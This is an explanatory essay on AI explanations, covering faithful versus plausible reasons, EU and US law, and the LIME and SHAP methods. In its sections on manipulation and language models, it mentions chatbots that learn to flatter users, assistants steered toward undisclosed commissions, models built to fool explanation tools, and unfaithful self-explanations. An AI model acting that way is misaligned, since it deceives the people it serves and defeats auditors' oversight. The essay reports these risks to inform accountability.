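# Requiring AI systems to explain their decisions: what it guards against and where explanations fail

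## What an explanation is and why people ask for one

Explainable artificial intelligence is the attempt to make automated systems give reasons for their decisions. An explanation is an account, meant for a person, of why a system reached a particular output, such as refusing a loan, flagging a tax return or ranking one job applicant above another. The United States and the European Union both have laws that call for explanations in some cases, and computer scientists have built many methods for producing them. Lawmakers and computer scientists hope that people who see the reasons can spot bias, error and manipulation, and can object.

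### One refused loan

A woman applies to a bank for a loan. A clerk enters her income, her debts and her years in her current job into a scoring model (a model that turns data about a person or case into a number or class). Her score falls below the bank's cut-off, so the bank refuses the loan. She knows only that the bank refused, while the clerk also knows the score. The managers may know little more, because the firm that sold them the model keeps its workings secret. The firm's engineers may be able to describe how they built the model without knowing what counted against her.

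*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) describes a system called IMPACT, which Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing schoolteachers. The city used its results in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the fired teachers could find nobody to tell them why they had lost their jobs.

Secrecy and complexity are separate obstacles to understanding a decision. Some scoring models are simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose the bank starts every applicant at 100 points, adds 20 for each year in the current job, subtracts 2 for each percentage point of income that goes on debt payments, and lends at 80 or above. An applicant with two years in her job and 45% of her income going on debt scores 100 + 40 − 90 = 50. Anyone with the scorecard can see that she was refused because of her debt payments. Many newer models are neural networks,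 which pass the data through many layers of multiplications and additions. A training procedure adjusts the numbers in those layers, often millions of them, until the outputs fit past cases. Nobody writes the rules, and it is usually impossible to say what any single number means.

An opaque model is one whose path from input to output people cannot follow by inspecting it. If a bank published every number in its neural network, the model would still be opaque, whereas people could follow a secret scorecard once the bank disclosed it.

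A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is a very large neural network that takes in text and continues it a fragment at a time, predicting which fragments are likely to come next. It is opaque for the same reason as the bank's network, but unlike that network, it will produce a fluent paragraph of reasons when someone asks why it gave an answer. It generates that paragraph the same way it generates all its other text, so the fluency is not evidence that the paragraph describes how the model produced the answer.

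The scorecard shows how the bank's system works in general, while the sum 100 + 40 − 90 gives the reason for one decision. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly distinguish a system's output, such as a refusal, from its process, meaning the design, data and procedures behind it. When a model is opaque, engineers can often describe the process at length but still be unable to tell the applicant why she was refused.

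Vredenburgh thinks that the general account is usually enough to hold a decision-maker responsible, and her best example comes from the Australian welfare system. To find people who had been overpaid benefits, the government's software spread each claimant's annual income evenly over the year's fortnights. If someone earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, the software credited her with 1,000 dollars in each of 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing and rightly claimed support. It could then issue a notice for a debt she did not owe. Many claimants had seasonal or irregular work, so there were many mistaken notices. Once public campaigns had made the method known, people could dispute their notices without a detailed account of how the software had produced their own.

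That works when the fault is in the rule. It would not help an applicant whose file contained a stranger's missed payments, because she would need to know what went into her own score.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it matches the process that produced the output. It is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. The distinction is older, but in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to stop conflating the two.

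Suppose the bank's network marked the applicant down because she applied at three in the morning, an hour associated with missed payments in the bank's records. The bank writes to her that her debts are too high for her income, which is a plausible explanation but an unfaithful one. She spends a year paying off her credit card, applies again after a night shift, and is refused again. A letter citing the time of her application would have been faithful, and although most people would have found it absurd, it would have helped her far more. She could have applied at noon, or complained that the bank was penalising night workers.

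Some ways of building an explainer make the misleading letter likely. For example, a developer can train a second model on reasons people have written for similar decisions, then have it write an explanation for each output. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such a system is good at producing plausible explanations, but they aren't guaranteed to reflect how the first model reached its output. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge would act on it with more confidence than on the prediction alone.

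Asking people whether an explanation is good therefore measures only its plausibility. If they could tell whether it matched the model, they would already understand the model and not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Testing faithfulness therefore requires experiments on the model, such as deleting the words an explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes.

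An explanation short enough to read can't be completely faithful, because it leaves things out and for some inputs will depart from what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness comes in degrees, and that researchers should ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use and range of cases. The field still works with much the same ideas. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis from Copenhagen (Sun, 2026), describes explanations as simplified approximations of what goes on inside a model. It also measures utility separately, meaning whether the explanation helps people do what they set out to do.

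### From a stated reason to a changed decision

The refused applicant benefits only if a person or system produces an explanation, the explanation is faithful, and she or somebody helping her understands it. She must also be able to act on it by correcting her file, appealing, or changing what the model counted against her.

The best-known official list overlaps with these steps without matching them. Phillips and colleagues set out four principles for systems that are meant to be explainable:

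- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. The principle sets no standard of quality.
- Meaningful: the people for whom the explanation is intended can understand it.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects how the system generated the output, which is close to what faithful means here.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its designers built it, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

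*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision. A bank can refuse a loan that would have gone bad but give a false reason, or make a bad decision and report its grounds exactly. The paper also acknowledges a tension between making an explanation accurate and making it meaningful to the person who receives it. A loan applicant may not understand a full account of a model's processing, but a simpler explanation may leave out what mattered. The knowledge-limits principle is about when a system should decline to answer, and none of the four principles requires that the person be able to act on the explanation.

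Vredenburgh argues that an explanation of why the state denied someone's benefits cannot help them overturn the denial unless there is an appeals process, and that an appeals process does little for people who cannot tell whether they should appeal. She also doubts that most people can use explanations unaided. When Indiana automated its welfare eligibility checks, applicants received notices of "failure to cooperate" and could no longer call a caseworker to ask which paper or signature was missing. She proposes that institutions provide free experts and advocates along with explanations.

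### What people want explanations for

Correcting mistakes is the most obvious use. An applicant who learns that the bank counted a loan she has already repaid can send proof.

People also use explanations to plan. Vredenburgh bases her case for a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy, which is people's ability to represent their interests to decision-makers, hold them to account, and adapt their own conduct to the rules. She thinks this matters most in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid and where some have authority over others, such as courts, welfare offices and, for many households, lenders. A borrower who knows that the bank weighs debt against income can spend two years reducing her debt, but without that knowledge she can only guess what to do. She also cannot plan unless she is fairly confident that mistakes can be corrected along the way.

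Exposing bias is harder. Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, who in 2012 and 2013 applied for several low-skill service jobs for which he was qualified and got none of them. All the applications included personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. He had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months before, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint against the companies. Most people in Behm's position have no lawyer in the family and would have learned nothing from the red score alone. Vredenburgh thinks they needed the employers' reason for considering the test relevant to the job, since that is the claim they would have had to challenge. Even with a reason, though, a single refusal seldom reveals discrimination. As she notes, US discrimination law relies on statistical patterns across many decisions and requires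 a justification once a pattern is found, so explanations here supplement the statistical evidence.

People also hope that explanations will expose manipulation, which can take two forms. A system may itself manipulate users, as when a chatbot whose training rewarded long conversations learns to flatter people or play on their worries, even though no one at the company intended it. An operator may also steer a system's outputs toward undisclosed ends, as when a shopping assistant recommends whatever earns its owner the largest commission. Operators have similar control on platforms that select what people read, and CNTI's *Enhancing Algorithmic Transparency* treats the extent of these platforms' control over what people see, especially news, as a central concern.

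A faithful explanation of the shopping recommendation would mention the commission, so the operator has a motive to supply a different one. Phillips and colleagues describe research showing that developers can build a model that answers an explanation tool's artificial test cases one way and real people another, so that the tool detects nothing wrong. If the system itself is steering the user, its stated reasons are also part of its output and may steer the user further. In both cases, someone who does not depend on the operator or the system for the explanation has to check it.

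None of this proves that people have a right to explanations. *No right to an explanation*, a philosophical reply, argues that they have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. Vredenburgh accepts that cost limits how much explanation can be required. This is one reason she asks for general rules rather than a personal account of every decision, and she would waive the requirement where little is at stake. A legislature could still require explanations because they catch mistakes, without settling whether anyone has a moral claim to them.

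### Do people do any better?

Sceptics reply that human decision-makers are opaque too. The classic source is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), which reviewed many psychology experiments and concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. On this account, people explain their behaviour by drawing on general ideas about what usually causes such behaviour. Their explanations therefore sound plausible, but they are accurate only when the real cause is noticeable and seems like a likely cause.

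In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known study, which *Stranger than Fiction* retells, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of nylon stockings and then gave their reasons. Position heavily influenced the choice, and shoppers picked the pair furthest to the right most often, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. In another experiment, which Nisbett and Wilson review, people wrote essays against their own opinions, believing that they had chosen to do so, and their opinions shifted towards the essays. When the experimenters asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. Phillips and colleagues reviewed this literature to see how well people would meet NIST's principles, and judged that people's explanations of their own decisions are largely unreliable.

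In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) use such findings to argue that a policy requiring a model to reveal its inner workings would hold it to a standard that no judge meets. Judges give reasons, they observe, but much of what influences a judge is below the level of conscious belief, and appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible. They still support some right to an explanation, but of the kind a human official gives, such as which factors counted and how heavily. Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* reduces the argument to two premises and rejects it. The first premise is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if they are, the worry that they should be more transparent is mistaken.

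Psychological evidence on the first premise has become less one-sided since 1977. People's stated reasons are an imperfect guide to their decisions, and how accurate those reasons are depends on the decision. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* compared the weight people said they gave each feature of an option with the weight that best fitted their choices. In these controlled tasks, the average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies (1 would be perfect agreement), and between a third and a half of participants described their method of choosing entirely correctly, two to three times as many as expected by chance. Parents choosing between schools were less accurate. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* found an average correlation of only 0.39 in one study, and in 16% of 2,828 choices, the weights parents stated would have led to a different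 school from the weights they appeared to use.

People seem to overestimate how well they understand the way other humans decide. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues believe this is why people object less to unexplained decisions by humans than by AI systems, as Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society.

But the second premise is weaker. If human reasons are often inventions, a model that merely matches the human standard may still produce the misleading letter about the applicant's debts. A supervisor or a court can also question a loan officer about his reasons, confront him with a similar applicant he accepted, and discipline him if his answers are unconvincing. Zerilli and colleagues respond that sanctions exist to correct the motives that lead people astray, and that machines have no such motives. That response addresses deterrence but not the applicant's interest in having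 someone who must answer to her and can reverse the decision. When a model makes the decision, that someone is the bank, which cannot answer her unless it can find out what its model did.

Scale also matters, because a model repeats its fault in every case it handles, as the Australian formula did. Zerilli and colleagues answer that some officials also decide for millions, and that high stakes call for high standards whoever decides. That is fair as far as the number of people affected goes, but a hundred loan officers make different mistakes, so an applicant whom one misjudges can try another. A model makes the same mistake about every applicant like her, and she will face it again at any other bank that licenses the model. Vredenburgh similarly says that personal explanations matter less where the law requires banks to use several different scoring models.

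In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a double standard for two kinds of situation. A practical reason for a double standard is that the bank can rerun its model on the same application with one entry changed, as many times as it likes, and see how the score changes. Nobody can do that with a loan officer, who will remember the first application and may have changed his mind since.

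## What the law requires organisations to explain

The refused loan applicant's right to demand a reason depends on where she lives and, in the European Union, on how much of the decision the bank automated. Three EU laws could help her. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs the use of personal data. The AI Act of 2024 governs AI systems and places extra duties on listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 governs lending to consumers.

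| Provision | When it applies | What the person gets | Who owes it, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | An organisation obtains personal data and will use it in a solely automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects | Without asking: notice of the automated decision, "meaningful information about the logic involved", and its significance and likely consequences | The organisation in charge of the data, to the person the data describe |
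| GDPR, Article 15 | The person asks | The same information, with a copy of her data | The same |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | A contract or the person's consent is the ground for the automated decision | Human intervention, a chance to give her view, a chance to contest | The same |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit check involves automated processing of personal data | On request: a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, a chance to give her view, and a review | The lender, to the borrower, from 20 November 2026 |
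| AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation takes a decision on the basis of a listed high-risk system's output, with serious effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or rights | On request: an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | The organisation using the system, to the person affected |

The scope of the GDPR duties depends on Article 22, which bars solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, permitted by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If a loan officer weighs the score against the rest of the file and makes up her own mind, the decision is no longer solely automated. The bank's duty to explain the model's logic is then doubtful, and applicants rarely know which kind of decision they received.

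The Consumer Credit Directive closes most of that gap for borrowers, because it applies whenever a credit check *involves* automated processing. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a human makes the final decision, but it requires less explanation of the model. A bank that told the applicant what part the score played and which considerations decided the outcome might comply without describing how the network arrived at 50 points instead of 80. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

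Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter of the act from those duties, so on a literal reading the delay may not affect it. But it covers only systems that count as high-risk, and a bank could argue that no system does until the classification rules apply, so relying on Article 86 before December 2027 would be risky for a borrower.

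### The quarrel over whether the right existed

For years lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gave anyone a right to an explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) argued against such a right in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears in recital 71, one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the regulation but are not legally binding. Article 22(3), which is binding, lists the rights to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision, but does not mention an explanation.

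Their argument about Articles 13 to 15 was based on timing. Organisations have to give the Article 13 notice when they collect the data, before any decision exists, so it can only describe how the system works in general. Article 15 repeats the same words, including "envisaged consequences", and Wachter and her colleagues read it the same way. On that reading, the bank would have to give the applicant the scorecard but not the sum 100 + 40 − 90.

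Selbst and Powles replied the same year, in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights under the regulation, above all the right to contest a decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, eventually took a similar position. It first addressed a simpler way of avoiding the duty.

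### When a score is itself the decision

Many lenders buy credit scores from an agency. The lender then makes the decision without knowing how the agency calculated the score, while the agency can claim that it only supplies a number.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) arose from this arrangement. A lender refused credit to a consumer based on a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, the consumer asked for information about the logic involved and for the erasure of his data. The German court hearing the case asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

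The CJEU held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision under Article 22, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the two considerations that mattered most. An insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases", and companies could avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between them if the law treated the score as mere preparation. Article 22 therefore still applies when a clerk signs off whatever outcome the score determines.

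The courts will have to decide how heavily a lender must rely on a score to count as drawing "strongly" on it. A bank that refuses nearly everyone below a cut-off falls within the ruling, but one that treats a bought score as a fifth of its own assessment may well not. Courts have begun to apply the principle. In November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), a trade-press report on a later case.

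### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading judgment on what an explanation must contain is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a contract to a customer, known as CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then called Bisnode Austria, found that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month.

She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to tell her about the logic involved. The company challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret. It also thought it had already told her enough by saying that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court disagreed. When CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city refused, saying the company had met its obligation, although it had given her nothing new. She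 then sued the city.

The Viennese court appointed an expert to work out what the company would have to disclose. His minimum was:

- the personal data that had gone into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value she received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value, for instance an age band.

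He also wanted the company to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was true. She had good reason to check, because the information the company had given CK showed that she had very good credit standing, while the operator had acted on a profile that classed her as not creditworthy. The company's account was not faithful, and she could tell only because it plainly contradicted the outcome.

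The CJEU ruled that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result it reached in their case. It reasoned largely from the article's purpose, which is mainly to help people contest automated decisions. The court also compared the word "meaningful" across the regulation's languages and held that the information should fit all the senses it found. Some versions suggest useful or relevant information, others important information, and the English and German words can also mean intelligible.

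An organisation must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. That wording is the closest EU law comes to requiring faithful explanations. The court told the company to explain how CK's actual profile came about, so describing an equal weighting would not be enough if the profile had come about in some other way.

Handing over the algorithm would not have been enough either, because the court held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. The organisation must explain the decision however complex the system is, and the person must be able to understand which of her data the system used. The CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how it used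 them.

The court also suggested, but did not prescribe, one form of explanation. For profiling of this kind, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. For example, the bank might tell the loan applicant that she would have scored 80 and received the loan if 30% of her income had gone on debt instead of 45%. Such explanations appeal to companies because they can find them just by rerunning the model.

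The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket exclusion for trade secrets, such as the Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a business secret. A company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case and can order full or partial disclosure. The company therefore cannot decide for itself what stays secret, and a public body may, unusually, see both the explanation and the system it describes.

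But the customer gained less than the expert had proposed. A separate part of Article 15 allows her to check that her personal data are correct, but the CJEU did not adopt the expert's list as a legal minimum or give her a general right to the comparison scores. Unless an authority or a court examines the system, she has to trust the company that its explanation matches the system. The ruling also came more than five years after the federal court first found in her favour, and it left the Viennese court to decide what the company had to do.

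### The Dutch regulator's draft

Explanations must be concise, intelligible and true to the procedure, which is a hard standard to meet in a letter. The most detailed attempt so far to show how is draft guidance that the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), published on 21 April 2026. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), the AP expects organisations to give two explanations. They give the general one without being asked, usually before the decision, and it covers the categories of data the system may use and the overall weight of each factor. They give the specific one on request, and it covers the data that affected a single decision, the weights of those data in that case, intermediate steps such as a score or a risk category, and how the data led to the outcome. Wachter and her colleagues had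 thought that the GDPR required only something like the general explanation.

The applicant should be able to read a short overview and click through to the details. In its account of the draft, the trade outlet PPC Land (2026) reports that the organisation normally has one month to answer, or three if the case is complex. As an example of what to avoid, the AP gives a letter refusing someone a loan because he "scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1". The approved version names the amount he asked to borrow as the factor that weighed most. Following an Amsterdam judgment, the AP also advises against "may", "could" and "possibly", because the reader learns very little about the actual reasons from a list of possible ones.

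The rules for trade secrets also apply when an organisation fears that applicants will game the system. The organisation may shorten its explanation if it can point to a concrete risk, but it must say that it has done so and why, and it cannot withhold the explanation altogether.

The draft then sorts models along a scale from insightful to opaque. Small decision trees, systems with a few rules, and simple formulas are at the insightful end. The AP's example is a model of house prices in Groningen, in which a home costs 100,000 euros plus 5,000 euros per square metre, so a home of 50 square metres costs 350,000 euros. The model is easy to explain because equal changes in size produce equal changes in price, the price never falls as the home gets larger, and few factors can interact.

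Larger trees, regressions with many variables and some machine-learning systems fall between the transparent and opaque models. An organisation can make these more transparent, mainly with factor weights and counterfactual statements, although the AP doubts that any existing technique gives a complete enough account on its own. According to the draft, no known technique explains the most opaque models well enough for automated decisions under the GDPR, so an organisation must establish before using one whether it can meet its duties at all. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) gives large neural networks as an example and concludes that organisations using them are unlikely to comply.

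The AP's position seems stricter than the CJEU judgment it builds on. A bank with an opaque network could give a refused applicant a correct counterfactual statement and argue, citing the CJEU, that a court might accept it. The AP could answer that one such statement does not describe the procedure "actually applied", and that the CJEU only allowed a national court to find it sufficient in a case like CK's. Both readings are tenable. If the AP's prevails, the right to an explanation would limit which models organisations may use for such decisions, and that would matter far more to banks than the wording of their letters.

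Under the draft, an organisation also cannot meet its duty by asking a language model to explain itself, because the model cannot assess its own parameters or training. The AP gives the example of a model that gives 3 as the square root of 9 and, when asked why, replies that 3 times 3 is 9. The reply is correct and supports the answer, but it doesn't show how the model produced that answer. A bank that used a chatbot to screen applications would therefore not meet its duty by sending out the chatbot's stated reasons.

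This guidance is not final. The consultation closed on 26 May 2026, and the last entry in Digital Policy Alert's timeline lists the responses as under consideration. The AP promised a finished text "later this year" in its notice for a CPDP workshop that month, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*. That text will still be one regulator's reading of the GDPR, and courts may read it differently. Guidance also won't help people who never ask. In an AP survey of 1,480 Dutch residents, which PPC Land also reports, nearly two in five did not know they could demand human intervention in an automated decision.

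### The Uber drivers

Drivers for ride-hailing apps have tested these rules harder than almost anyone. In April 2023 the Amsterdam court of appeal largely granted requests by drivers for Uber and its rival Ola for information about how the companies' algorithms worked, as Metikoš (2023) describes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"). The largest penalty, however, came from a regulator.

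In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber €824,990,000. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, between 2018 and 2022 the company breached Article 22 by letting software suspend drivers with no human involved, and Article 13 by telling drivers too little about it. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which a human rights group took to the French regulator, the CNIL. The AP took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

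Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers flagged for suspected fraud. Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* gives examples of such fraud, including taking needless detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Low customer ratings could also lead to a block and, the Dutch data protection authority found, to permanent removal. Uber disputes the finding on permanent removal, saying it never automated such decisions. It also calls the fine disproportionate, noting that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. It has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

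The fine is large, about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover by PPC Land's calculation, against a legal maximum of 4%. But it is limited evidence about explanations, because the AP has not published how it divided the fine between the two breaches, and the central complaint was that no person looked at the decisions. Even a perfect explanation would not have spared Uber a fine. An earlier penalty is more relevant. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that in December 2023 the same complaint led to a €10 million fine for failing to inform drivers. Uber is contesting that fine too.

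Other companies may be breaking the rule without realising it, because a firm that does not know it has automated a decision will not explain it. ANP's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* reports that the AP checked a sample of Dutch debt collectors and thought it likely that some were making fully automated decisions without knowing it.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission published a Digital Omnibus proposal to amend the GDPR, separate from the amendment to the AI Act. It would turn the article from an individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions, and would make clear that a company can rely on software alone even where a human could have decided. PPC Land still described it as a proposal in August 2026, and judged that the Uber case would have looked different under it. The Dutch government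 has objected that some of the changes weaken core principles of data protection.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit for decades, whatever technology they use. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down a consumer generally has 30 days from receiving the completed application to notify her. The lender must either state the specific principal reasons or tell her she can ask for them. It may not simply say that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

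The official commentary on Regulation B requires a lender's stated reasons to accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. The lender must disclose a real reason, such as the age of a car in the commentary's example, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. If the bank in the earlier example marked the applicant down for applying at three in the morning, and that was a principal reason, the letter has to mention the hour. Citing her debts instead would break the rule. However, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so the letter may not tell her how much would have to change. The commentary also suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

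In Circular 2022-03, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied this to opaque models. It said a lender could not use the complexity of its algorithm as an excuse for failing to identify the reasons. Circular 2023-03 added that ticking the nearest item on the bureau's sample form was not enough if the item did not reflect the real reason. The bureau withdrew Circular 2022-03 in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Lenders and applicants lost a plain statement of how the bureau would read the rules in such cases, but circulars only interpret the law. The act, the regulation and its commentary contain no exception for complex models, and applicants can still sue.

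These federal duties concern only credit, so they would not have helped Kyle Behm, whose job applications failed because of a personality test. States have begun to fill the gap. California's privacy regulator has adopted rules for technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. From 1 January 2027, people there will be able to ask a business to explain the system's logic and how the business used the output in their case. As under the GDPR, the rules do not apply when a human really makes the decision.

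Colorado's rules are due to take effect on the same day, after lawmakers delayed an act they had passed in 2024. The act as first passed would have required more than California's rules after a refusal. An organisation would have had to give its principal reasons without being asked, including how far the AI system contributed and what data it used, and to offer a chance to correct the data and appeal.

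### Systems that steer people

All these duties apply only when there is a decision about a person. A feed that keeps users scrolling, or a shopping assistant that favours whatever earns its owner the most, can work without making what the law counts as a decision about the user, so these duties may not apply.

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms that recommend content or products to set out in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems, meaning the criteria that matter most and the reasons for their relative importance. Platforms must also describe any options users have to change these parameters. The largest platforms must offer at least one recommendation option that does not rely on profiling the user.

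A marketplace whose ranking depended mainly on commission would have to disclose that. But the disclosure describes the system in general, not why a user saw a particular item. It is also limited by what the operator knows. If a model trained to lengthen visits does so by worrying people, a platform unaware of this can truthfully list "predicted time spent" as its main parameter without mentioning the worry. Article 27 applies to platforms that spread information to the public, and a chatbot answering one user in private does not easily fit that description.

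The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, has proposed a policy statement on AI outputs that companies steer towards undisclosed objectives. Agencies use such statements to announce how they intend to enforce existing law. Under this one, the owner of the shopping assistant could face enforcement action over a hidden commission, but the shopper would not be entitled to ask why the assistant recommended a particular kettle.

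## Explaining a scoring model from its inputs and outputs

Even when a scoring model is opaque, a bank can rerun it on an application with some of the entries changed. Several of the most widely used explanation methods do this thousands of times and summarise the results. The summary may be a counterfactual explanation or a set of feature weights, which measure how much each input contributed to one output. Researchers call these methods post-hoc because they work on a model that has already been trained.

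### A simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It relies on the fact that a complicated model may behave simply close to one case, just as a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight. To explain one output, the software does the following:

1. It makes many altered copies of the case. For a text it deletes words at random, and for a loan application it can shift the numbers a little.
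2. It runs the opaque model on every copy and records the outputs.
3. It gives each copy a weight that shrinks with distance from the original.
4. It fits a simple model to the copies and their outputs, usually a sum of a few weighted inputs, with the closest copies counting most.
5. It reports the weights in that sum as the explanation.

LIME picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where f is the opaque model. L adds up the squared differences between the outputs of f and g over all the copies, with each difference multiplied by the copy's closeness π. Ω penalises g for being too complicated to read.

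Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a model that sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The model classified about 94% of the test messages correctly. But in one explanation, the words that mattered included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The model had learned a quirk of that collection and would have done badly on messages from anywhere else. Neither the accuracy figure nor the raw predictions would have revealed this.

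LIME's explanation depends on how wide a neighbourhood the user chooses. Suppose a network gives 50 points to everyone who spends more than 40% of their income on debt payments, and adds 5 points for each percentage point below 40. An applicant spends 45%. If LIME uses copies of her that spend between 43% and 47%, they all score 50, and debt gets a weight of zero. If the copies range from 30% to 60%, those with less debt score higher, and debt becomes the main reason for her low score. Both explanations are accurate for the range they cover. The zero weight is useful to her if she is considering paying off a small store card, but it would mislead her if she could clear a third of her debts.

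The weights also depend on chance, because the software makes its copies at random. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this, since distant copies have little influence. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes that and identifies the sampling as one source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. A bank that ran LIME twice on the same application could get different weights and have to decide which to send. It could at least measure how well the simple model fits the copies, as Ribeiro and colleagues suggest, and say so when the fit is poor.

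### Sharing out the score

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) used them to divide a model's output among its inputs, and called the method SHAP.

The calculation starts from the model's average output over all applicants and ends at the output for this one. In between, it fixes her inputs one at a time and notes how far the average moves at each step. The size of each step can depend on the order, so the method averages over every possible order. The weight of input j is

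φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where d is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out j. |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and an exclamation mark means a factorial, so that 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S keep the applicant's values and the rest vary. The second bracket is therefore the change from fixing j as well, and the first is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j.

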